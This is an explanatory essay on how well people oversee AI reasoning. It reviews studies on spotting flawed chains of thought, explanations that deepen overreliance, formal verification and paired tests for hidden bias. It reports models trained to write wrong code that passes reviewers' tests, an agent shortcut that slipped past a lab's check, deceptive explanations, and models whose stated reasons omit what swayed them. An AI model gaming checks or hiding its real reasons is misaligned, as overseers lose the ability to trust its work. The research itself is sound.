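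The tone of the chain also affected how often readers reported errors. The researchers changed a few words in each chain, using "might" and "perhaps" for a hedged version and "definitely" and "it is evident that" for a confident one. Readers reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while their agreement and trust barely changed. These rates appear to include reports about chains without flaws, because the average for the three kinds of flawed chain alone would be about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some real errors. The effect of tone was largest for omissions.

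These figures come from crowd workers who had no training in the task and spent a median of 6.8 minutes on it. They judged moral questions, which often have no definite answer, and researchers had planted the flaws. An accountant who knows the expense rules might notice a missing condition more often. But each participant read only one chain and answered direct questions about errors, so they may have been more alert than someone working through a queue.

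The wording of the question is also a problem. Someone who noticed a missing step could reasonably have answered that there was no "factual or logical error". When Park and colleagues put nearly the same question to an AI model, it caught 31% of the omissions, and 79% when the prompt defined the three flaws, with no increase in false alarms. They did not test the definitions on people, so it is unclear how much a simple checklist would help human reviewers.

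### Why omissions matter most

Of the three flaws, omissions matter most here because hidden reasoning is an omission. The only fault in the explanation for the £240 dinner may be the missing line about the finance director.

This omission is probably harder to notice than the ones in the experiment. Park and colleagues removed sentences that the argument needed, so a careful reader could find the gap by asking how one step led to the next. The sentence missing from the explanation of the dinner describes what influenced the model, and the argument reads well without it. The 39.4% figure therefore probably overstates how often reviewers would notice hidden reasoning.

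The figure may also be too low for ordinary omissions. Park and colleagues point out that some of the deleted steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. If a chain goes from "a man is parked across a wheelchair ramp" to "he is acting wrongly", most readers will supply the missing premise and see no error. Such omissions do little harm, and a reviewer who ignores them is not necessarily careless.

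Omissions are also common in chains that nobody has tampered with. When Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models and had an AI model classify the flaws, omissions were the most frequent type.

### How many flawed cases get through

The flag rates allow an estimate of how much a reviewer achieves by reading. Suppose the accountant reads 1,000 explanations, 50 of which contain an omission, and flags them at the same rates as the participants in the experiment. She flags about 20 of the 50 flawed explanations (39.4%) and about 147 of the 950 sound ones (15.5%). She approves the remaining 833 cases, of which about 30, or 3.6%, are flawed, compared with 5% of the original 1,000.

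In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the flawed share among approved cases is

$$r=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The numerator counts the flawed cases she lets through, and the denominator counts all the cases she lets through. When explanations look equally good in sound and flawed cases, *d* equals *f*, so *r* equals *p* and being stricter does not help. If she rejected half the claims on this basis, she would stop 25 flawed ones and 475 sound ones, and 5% of the 500 she approved would still be flawed.

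For contradictions, the same calculation gives 1.9%, so reading removes more than half of the risk when the fault is visible. The estimate for omissions also improves if the reader has her own view of the answer. If every flawed explanation led to a wrong verdict and every sound one to a right verdict, the rates from the experiment would be 48% and 4%, and about 2.8% of approved cases would be flawed. But that improvement depends on the readers having their own opinions about the moral questions, and an accountant reviewing a stranger's dinner expense would have no comparable opinion about it.

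Reading may be more useful for choosing which cases to investigate. Checking the 167 cases the reviewer flags would find about 20 flawed explanations (12%), while checking 167 random cases would find about 8. But if the firm refuses every flagged claim without checking, it turns down about 147 claims with sound explanations to stop about 20 with flawed ones.

All these figures count flawed explanations, not bad payments. To estimate how many bad payments get through, the firm would also need to know how often omissions accompany wrong decisions.

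### Working out which steps mattered

Reviewers also read a chain of thought to learn what the decision was based on. The accountant might want to know whether the client meeting or the number of diners influenced the decision more, so that she can check that one. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can work this out from the text.

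They had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 simple school mathematics problems, and split the resulting chains into sentences. To find out which sentences influenced a later one, they did the following:

1. They chose a target sentence and deleted one of the sentences before it, leaving the others in place. They never deleted the sentence immediately before the target.
2. They had the model continue from the shortened text. They turned off the random element in its choice of words, so that only the deletion could change the result.
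3. Another language model rated how similar the new sentence was in meaning to the original target, from 0 to 10. A score of 2 or less meant that the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and a score of 8 or more meant that it had not. The researchers left out the cases in between.

They then showed 80 people with university degrees the text up to the target and asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a hint, participants could see how the target would have begun without the sentence that influenced it. Each person answered 50 questions and could earn a bonus for a high score.

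Participants scored 29% on average, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time. A committee of reviewers could therefore agree on what drove a decision and still be wrong.

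One question shows why the task is so hard. The problem asks how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct choice was a filler sentence about working through the problem step by step. When the researchers deleted it, the model wrote something else. A more natural choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the distance, but deleting that sentence made no difference, presumably because the distance was still in the question.

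This example also shows the limits of the test. The deletions changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer. A sentence about proceeding step by step may affect the order in which the model mentions things without affecting the total. Levy and colleagues also used only problems that the models solved correctly, so the test does not measure whether people can spot a mistake. Someone who cannot tell which sentence led to another might still notice an arithmetic error, such as 3 times 60 being given as 200.

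Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's chains (37.8%) than on Qwen-3's (20.9%), where they did worse than chance. The usual ways of following an argument seem to have led readers of Qwen-3's chains away from the right answer. Levy and colleagues' finding gives the accountant reason to be wary of concluding from a chain that "the client meeting decided it".

### Do explanations make wrong advice more convincing?

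People who miss the faults in an explanation may be no worse off than if they had never read it. More seriously, the explanation may persuade them to accept an answer they would otherwise have rejected. Researchers test for this by comparing people who see only the AI's answer with people who also see an explanation, and looking separately at cases where the answer is wrong.

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) ran such a test with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each examined 80 images alongside a model's suggested finding, such as pneumonia, which was right 70% of the time. They saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the images. For the rest, they also saw a written explanation, a map highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced the model, or both.

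Across all cases, the type of explanation did not significantly affect accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only the written explanation were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The written explanations misled participants most when the facts in them were mostly correct. Participants were then about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than if they had seen no explanation. They still ranked the written explanations highest, and they believed the system with maps was less accurate than the one with text, although the same model produced the suggestions for both.

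*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) reports a similar result from a field experiment in business, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales made people rely on the recommendations more, which Lane and Boussioux link to the mental load of screening many proposals quickly. An earlier abstract, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), identifies the AI as GPT-4, which is now an old model.

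Greater reliance is harmful only if the advice is bad. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* quotes a press report on what appears to be the same experiment. According to the report, reviewers deferred more to incorrect AI decisions when the model explained them. "Incorrect" seems to mean that the AI disagreed with human experts, since iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* mentions an expert panel whose decisions the evaluators rejected. Experts can misjudge a new idea too, so this is a weaker standard than an X-ray finding that three radiologists have checked.

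The effect can be larger when somebody designs the explanation to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, asked 1,192 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then let them revise their ratings after seeing an AI's verdict. About half rated news headlines. A wrong verdict on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation lowered it by a further 0.72.

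People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe a deceptive explanation of it. But participants did notice some bad arguments, as deceptive explanations of false headlines persuaded them less when the verdict would not have followed even if the explanation had been true. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that readers were much better at spotting a faulty argument than a missing fact. Danry and colleagues generated their explanations with GPT-3 and kept only the better ones, so their experiment shows what a deliberate deceiver could do but provides little evidence about ordinary errors.

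In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters labelled items with various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, seeing its judgment, evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct label by about half compared with having no help. Seeing only the judgment also made raters less accurate, but that drop, unlike the first, was not statistically significant. This suggests that the explanation did extra damage but does not prove it, because the difference between the two drops may not be significant.

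The other result comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), a study that showed people full reasoning traces, which are raw chains of thought. The participants were high school graduates who could follow the science in an entrance examination for Indian engineering colleges but would struggle to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

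The last column of the table applies the formula for approved cases to their results. It shows what share of accepted answers would be wrong if only 5% of all answers were wrong and people behaved the same way.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Wrong share of accepted answers, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 4.5% |
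| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 3.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 4.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 3.5% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same number of wrong ones. This does not support the paper's conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The results for people who saw an argument that a model wrote afterwards to defend the answer come closer to that pattern, but their acceptance of wrong answers was still only about four percentage points higher. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce differences of that size.

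The benefit was small even in the best case. With a full trace, people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If 5% of the model's answers were wrong, 3.7% of the accepted answers would be wrong, which is almost the same as the figure for omissions from Park and colleagues' quite different experiment. The last column is only a rough guide, because people would probably accept more answers of every kind if they knew that the model was usually right.

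Whether readers found a trace helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Their doubts after an unhelpful trace therefore seem to have been more reliable than their confidence after a helpful one.

### When explanations help

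Explanations also improved people's decisions in some of the experiments. In the X-ray study, the written explanation and the map together raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points over no explanation when right advice came with mostly correct facts and wrong advice came with many errors. A doctor could compare the text with the highlighted area and the image. If the text described fluid at the base of the lung but the map highlighted the shoulder, she had reason to doubt the suggestion. When the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice, the combination appeared to make participants less accurate than no explanation, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

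In practice, a reviewer does not know whether the explanation is accurate only when the advice is right. If wrong advice usually comes with visible errors in the explanation, explanations will help her on balance. They lose that advantage if the model gives accurate facts but reaches a wrong conclusion.

Another option is to show reviewers arguments both for and against an answer. The accountant might read that the employee had a client meeting that afternoon, but also that the receipt names no client, which gives her a reason to look further. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who read both arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they accepted more right ones than people who saw no explanation. Both improvements over seeing the answer alone were about seven points, which is too small to be sure of with groups of this size. The argument against the answer also has to mention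 the right weakness, and a model that missed a problem when making a decision may miss it again when criticising that decision.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a way to predict whether an explanation can help. It compares two decision-makers who make the best possible use of the information they have. One has only the judgments that people made without an explanation, and the other also has the explanation. If they perform almost equally well, the explanation contains almost nothing useful that people had not already taken into account, so reading it more carefully can't help them much.

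A reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations helped people more with one task than with the other. In the first, people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion. Their accuracy hardly improved, and the explanations added almost nothing to what they could already see. In the second, people tried to identify deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation improved their performance.

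The accountant learns nothing from "the receipt shows four diners" if the receipt is already on her screen. The client's name and the meeting time would be new to her, but they would help only if she could confirm them. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on the wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies.

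## Checking the answer without relying on the explanation

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of five cooperating AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out a task in many steps. The agents had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, before they answered. A reviewer would have to read the messages to learn how the agents reached their answer, but could check whether it is right by taking a list of presidents' birthplaces and finding the westernmost and easternmost on a map.

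The accountant does much the same when she looks for the client meeting in the office diary. Some tasks allow this kind of check much more than others.

### What a check requires

A reviewer can judge an answer on evidence of her own if

- checking the answer takes less work than producing it;
- a source, measurement or test exists that did not come from the model;
- she has the expertise to use it;
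- an error would show in the output.

The £240 dinner meets these conditions fairly well. Checking the diary takes a minute, the model did not write it, and the accountant knows the rule about clients. If no client came, the approval will conflict with the diary.

The table ranks six kinds of task from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Task | What the reviewer can do | What may still escape her |
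|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Redo the sum with a calculator | Wrong figures at the start |
| Cited facts | Open the source and find the passage | Errors in the source, or a qualification elsewhere in it |
| Tested code | Run the program on cases with known results | Faults on inputs that nobody tried |
| A diagnosis | Examine the patient or order another test | Conditions that the test does not detect |
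| A long research project | Repeat key experiments and compare the work with earlier research | Poor choices buried in the data or the method |
| A forecast | Check the figures and assumptions behind it | Whether it will come true |

A research project is easier to check than a forecast because an expert with enough time can repeat an experiment, while a bank cannot find out today whether a borrower will repay in 2030. Even the outcome may not show whether the forecast was good. If a model gives each of ten borrowers a 90% chance of repaying and one defaults, all ten estimates may have been correct.

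Most real outputs mix several of these tasks. A report recommending a new supplier might contain a sum, a quotation from a contract and a prediction about next year's prices. The reviewer can confirm the sum and the quotation quickly, but their accuracy should not persuade her that the prediction is right.

### Explanations as a guide to the evidence

An explanation can make an answer easier to check even if the reviewer does not trust the explanation. Fok and Weld (2023) go further in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that when an AI advises a person on a decision, its explanation is useful only to the extent that it helps her verify the advice. They accept that explanations have other uses, such as helping developers find faults in a model.

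Fok and Weld illustrate the idea with a maze. An AI claims that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze, but if the AI draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but checking a proposed solution is fast.

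The drawn route helps the person check only some claims. If it crosses a wall, she learns that this route fails, but another might exist. If the AI claims that one of three exits is the nearest, she learns little about the other two from a route to that exit. Fok and Weld suggest that showing the shortest route to all three would solve the problem. She could then compare the lengths, but she would still have to trust that each route was the shortest to its exit. A manager would have the same difficulty checking that a supplier is the cheapest available, because ruling out a lower price is harder than confirming the one quoted.

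The same style of explanation can work for one question and fail for another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a reliable biography that says so, the reader can verify the answer from that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns very little about whether the classification is right. In Fok and Weld's example, the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

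To support their claim, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from published experiments. They looked for complementary performance, meaning that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It appeared in all five results where the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in three of the other 24. In those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

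This pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The decision was not always obvious. In two experiments that asked questions about long texts, they classed an interactive exchange as allowing verification and a fixed written argument as not allowing it. That distinction is reasonable, but someone else might have classified the experiments differently, and with only five positive cases, a few changes would matter.

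If they are right, an explanation's faithfulness matters less for a single decision than it seems. A person can check a route through a maze just as easily if the AI copied it as if the AI found it by searching.

Easy verification can make even a poor model useful. Suppose a reviewer can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and does the task herself when it is wrong. If the AI is right with probability *a* and she is right with probability *h* on the cases it gets wrong, their joint accuracy is

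$$a+(1-a)h$$

In an example from Fok and Weld, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they are right 82% of the time. For the hypothetical hospital tool DocBot, the formula gives 98%, compared with 80% for a doctor who overrules the tool whenever she disagrees.

### The effort of checking

A reviewer who can check an answer may still decide it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against what they gain by being right. If so, overreliance (accepting an AI's wrong answer) should fall when checking becomes easier or a correct answer becomes more valuable.

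They tested this in experiments with 731 online workers, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

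In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50. This fits the theory, since people can solve a small maze almost as quickly as they can check a route through it, while a large one takes much longer to solve than to check.

Other participants received the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who had no explanation. The directions described the same kind of route as the highlighting, but participants had to trace each step on the maze to use them. This result matters for language models because their self-explanations are mostly text. The accountant may be more likely to check a claim if the model links to the right afternoon in the diary than if it writes a paragraph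 about the meeting.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried making errors impossible to miss. In one version, the route changed from red to blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. With so few people, the true overreliance rate may not be zero. In a separate experiment with 114 people, participants overrelied less when each correct maze earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned one cent. A fixed bias towards trusting machines would not easily explain this difference.

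These experiments show what explanations can do under very favourable conditions, because the researchers built the routes so that every wrong answer contained a visible fault. Explanations this easy to check are rare in practice. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques whose results take much less work to check than doing the task. The version with the blue line also depended on software that could detect where the route crossed a wall, and such software could reject the route without showing it to anyone.

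### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check proofs with a proof assistant such as Lean, which tests whether each step follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. The author has to write the proof in Lean's formal language and cannot justify a step by calling it obvious.

Suppose a model claims to have proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers. (Euclid proved this long ago, but it shows how the check works.) One way to state the claim formally is that for every whole number *n*, starting from 0, there is a larger number *p* that is prime:

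$$\forall n\ \exists p\ (p>n\ \text{and}\ p\ \text{is prime})$$

In the proof, *p* is a prime that divides one more than the product of all the numbers from 1 to *n*. If *p* were no larger than *n*, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide the difference, 1, which no prime can do. So *p* is larger than *n*.

Suppose the model writes that the product plus 1 is always prime itself, which is false because *n* = 4 gives 25. A human reader might miss the error because the conclusion is true and the argument resembles the correct one. Lean would reject the step, so the reviewer would know something is wrong without reading the model's chain of thought or even the proof.

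What Lean cannot tell her is whether the formal statement says what she meant. Suppose the model replaces "and" with "if … then":

$$\forall n\ \exists p\ (\text{if}\ p>n\ \text{then}\ p\ \text{is prime})$$

This looks similar but is trivial to prove by choosing *p* = 0. Since 0 is never larger than *n*, the condition after "if" is always false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem no longer implies anything about how many primes there are.

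The reviewer therefore has a short list of things to do:

1. Run Lean on the file herself.
2. Search for the word "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, and list the axioms that the proof assumes.
3. Compare the formal statement, and any definitions that the model wrote for it, with the original claim.

She also has to trust Lean, but the core of the program that does the checking is small, and other people can examine it.

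In August 2026, OpenAI applied this method to research problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the results, people prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that each problem had been open for at least ten years, that the manuscript is 249 pages long, and that none of the proofs contthe "sorry" placeholder, which Lean uses to mark a missing proof.

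A mathematician who wants to know whether the results are true can thus concentrate on ten formal statements and the definitions behind them. Someone still has to check that these match the intended mathematics, especially since the model that found the arguments also formalised them. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of work from 2025 and 2026, calls this check "semantic review". It takes a minute for prime numbers, but a problem in quantum complexity may need one of the few people who know the field well enough to notice a subtly wrong definition.

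Without a formal proof, the expert has much more to do. In February 2026, OpenAI released a model's attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the correctness of such attempts is "hard to establish without expert review".

### What experts find in finished work

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so people who know the subject have to judge whether an experiment used suitable data and whether its result matters. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and further credit for experiments. The original researchers, who were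 unusually well qualified to judge the work, then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The graders rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rating their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they had tested their ideas on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked and presented weak negative results as real findings. The graders also found the writing dense and said the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

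This result is encouraging for human review, because the experts could see what was wrong from the finished paper. However, it does not measure how reliably they can do so. Both papers were poor, so the experiment cannot show how often the same experts would reject a good one. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months of work on the question they may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these possible biases and have published much of the material so that others can judge it. Each review took an expert days, so the study could cover only two papers.

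Ordinary reviewers have less time and often less relevant knowledge. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half the papers that the first accepted. To get the kind of review Kirgis and colleagues obtained, an organisation would need to find people who have already worked on the same problem, and many organisations use AI because they have no such people.

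Expertise is also of limited use when the fault does not appear in the output. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the results fell within the laboratory's allowed margin and the agent passed.

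The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work. A more precise answer key might not have helped, because the numbers were nearly right. Running the same analysis on other groups of flies might have exposed the shortcut, since one fly is not always typical of its group.

In another task from the laboratory, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a simple plot of the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, something has gone wrong with the data. This check takes seconds and does not depend on the agent's explanation of its work, but it does require someone who knows how flies walk.

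But the plot can look right when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them and doesn't adjust for this, every label can shift by one video frame. The legs still alternate on the plot, and the program runs without an error message. To catch the mistake, Ryo would need to check the timing, for example by comparing some of the labels with the frames where a leg leaves the ground.

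### When training teaches a model to pass the check

The shifted labels are an accident, but training can also make errors harder to find, because developers often reward a model for answers that people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to score well on those predictions. The first model can raise its score by giving correct answers or by making errors that the raters do not notice.

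*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the second effect with two small models of the time. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases.

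Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of the wrong answers. For the stories, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward system and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For the programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the students checking them spent slightly longer on each program than before.

The programming result is more troubling for this kind of review because the students were not relying on an explanation. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so during training they rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34. After this training, the model produced wrong programs that passed all three to five tests a student wrote, while wrong programs from the earlier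 version typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier version's program had passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

The students' tests did not depend on anything the model said, but they closely resembled the tests used in its training. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct by the full standard, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

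Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the story task. The software cut the stories so short that the model being trained lacked the information to answer in about 86–88% of cases, and the scoring model was never given the story. The model being trained could therefore learn to sound persuasive but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

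Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the story task with the full text and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed at around 50%, the level of guessing. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy fell back to near chance. Unlike the original model, however, the newer one did not become less accurate as its score rose. So the missing text explains much of the failure to learn, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

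The critique by Chandna and colleagues weakens the claim that normal training teaches models to mislead people. It does not overturn the findings about the human evaluators, because they did not repeat that part of the study. They also did not retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of its problem descriptions. A strict limit on the length of the model's programs may also have encouraged dense code that was harder to read. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval can in principle encourage models to mislead, but they mainly doubt that the effect is as large as Wen and colleagues reported.

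A firm could create the same incentive without intending to. Suppose it trains its expense model on the accountant's past decisions, and she always checks the diary but never opens the receipts. Training would then penalise the model for approving claims that conflict with the diary, but not for approving claims that conflict only with a receipt. If she also opens the receipts sometimes, and the firm keeps some of those cases out of the training data, she is more likely to find errors that her usual check misses.

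## Finding influences that the explanation leaves out

Suppose the office diary shows that a client did come to the £240 dinner, so the accountant confirms that the approval was correct. The model may still have approved the claim because of the line about the finance director, in which case it would have approved the claim even if no client had come. The accountant can't discover this by checking the answer, because the answer is right.

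The problem is worse when a decision could reasonably go either way. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a loan officer, read two applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other without citing religion in either explanation. The stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for the income, and the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts.

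A bank employee who reviewed only one of the two decisions would find little to object to, because the debt figure is accurate and banks do weigh debts against credit history. She would have to compare both decisions to see the fault.

### Counting the answers that a cue changed

Testers make this comparison deliberately in a paired test, the method used in the hint experiments on unfaithful explanations. Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions and picks option A for 20 of them. A tester then adds a cue that points to A and asks the same questions again, and the model picks A for 60.

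Some of those 60 would have been A anyway, but no more than 20, because the model picked A only 20 times without the cue. If *s* is the number of questions answered A both times, the number that moved to A is

$$60-s,\qquad 0\le s\le 20$$

So the cue caused at least 40 of the 60 A answers, and possibly all 60 if it also pushed the model away from A on the original 20. But each of the 60 explanations may contain a reasonable argument for A, and nothing in any one of them shows whether the cue caused that answer.

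This calculation assumes that the model always answers the same prompt in the same way. But models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change between runs even when the prompt doesn't. If a model approves a borderline claim half the time whatever the email says, it will approve the claim with the director's line and refuse it without the line in a quarter of such paired runs. The accountant's two runs of the dinner claim therefore gave her good reason to suspect that the line influenced the model, but didn't prove it. Ten approvals out of ten with the line and one out of ten without it would be much stronger evidence.

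Arcuschin and colleagues deal with chance by counting the changes in both directions. Suppose a bank runs 2,500 loan applications in two versions, and 220 succeed only when the applicant belongs to a minority religion, while 130 succeed only when the applicant belongs to the majority one. If religion made no difference, the 350 changed decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than twice in a million. The size of the effect is the difference between the two counts divided by the number of applications:

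$$\frac{220-130}{2500}=3.6\%$$

In the real test, which also used 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

If the 130 changes in the opposite direction happened by chance, roughly 130 of the 220 probably did too. So the bank could be almost certain that religion affects the model's decisions and still be unable to tell a particular applicant whether it affected hers.

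### What the test needs

Paired tests are older than language models. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan changed only the names on resumes, using names such as Emily and Lakisha. The names significantly affected how often employers called applicants back for an interview, even though an employer could have defended each rejection separately.

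Whoever runs the test must be able to submit an altered input to the model, but doesn't need to see its internals. A recruiter who receives a finished shortlist from a vendor's software may not be able to change a resume and resubmit it, and a rejected applicant almost certainly can't.

Detecting a weak influence also takes many runs. In the bank example, 100 applications instead of 2,500 would produce about nine changed decisions in one direction and five in the other. Fourteen coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time, so the bank would learn almost nothing. Arcuschin and colleagues used between 766 and 2,500 inputs for each influence they tested. A reviewer could not run such a test for every case, but her employer could run it once and share the results with all its reviewers.

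Finally, somebody has to guess what the influence might be. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step. A language model read 30 inputs from each set and suggested features that might affect the decision. The software then produced versions of each input with more or less of the feature. Another model rejected 42% of the suggested features because the edits also changed something else. The researchers did not count a feature as hidden if the reasoning cited it as a justification in more than 30% of the changed decisions.

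They applied this method to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In all three tasks they found hidden influences of gender and of race or ethnicity, which favoured women and minority applicants. Earlier researchers had found the hiring effects by hand, but the automated search also found influences that an auditor might not have thought to test. QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers for a software job whose description did not mention languages, and two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone.

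In a test, the search detected 34 of the 40 secret preferences that the researchers had planted in one model. Its individual findings on the real tasks are less certain, since about a third of the reported effects had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues also leave it to the user to decide whether an influence is improper. For example, a bank might have a legitimate reason to care whether an applicant can read the loan agreement.

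The search can still test only the features that a person or model proposes. A firm might confirm that directors' names have no effect on its expense model and never discover that the model is more lenient towards claims written in fluent English.

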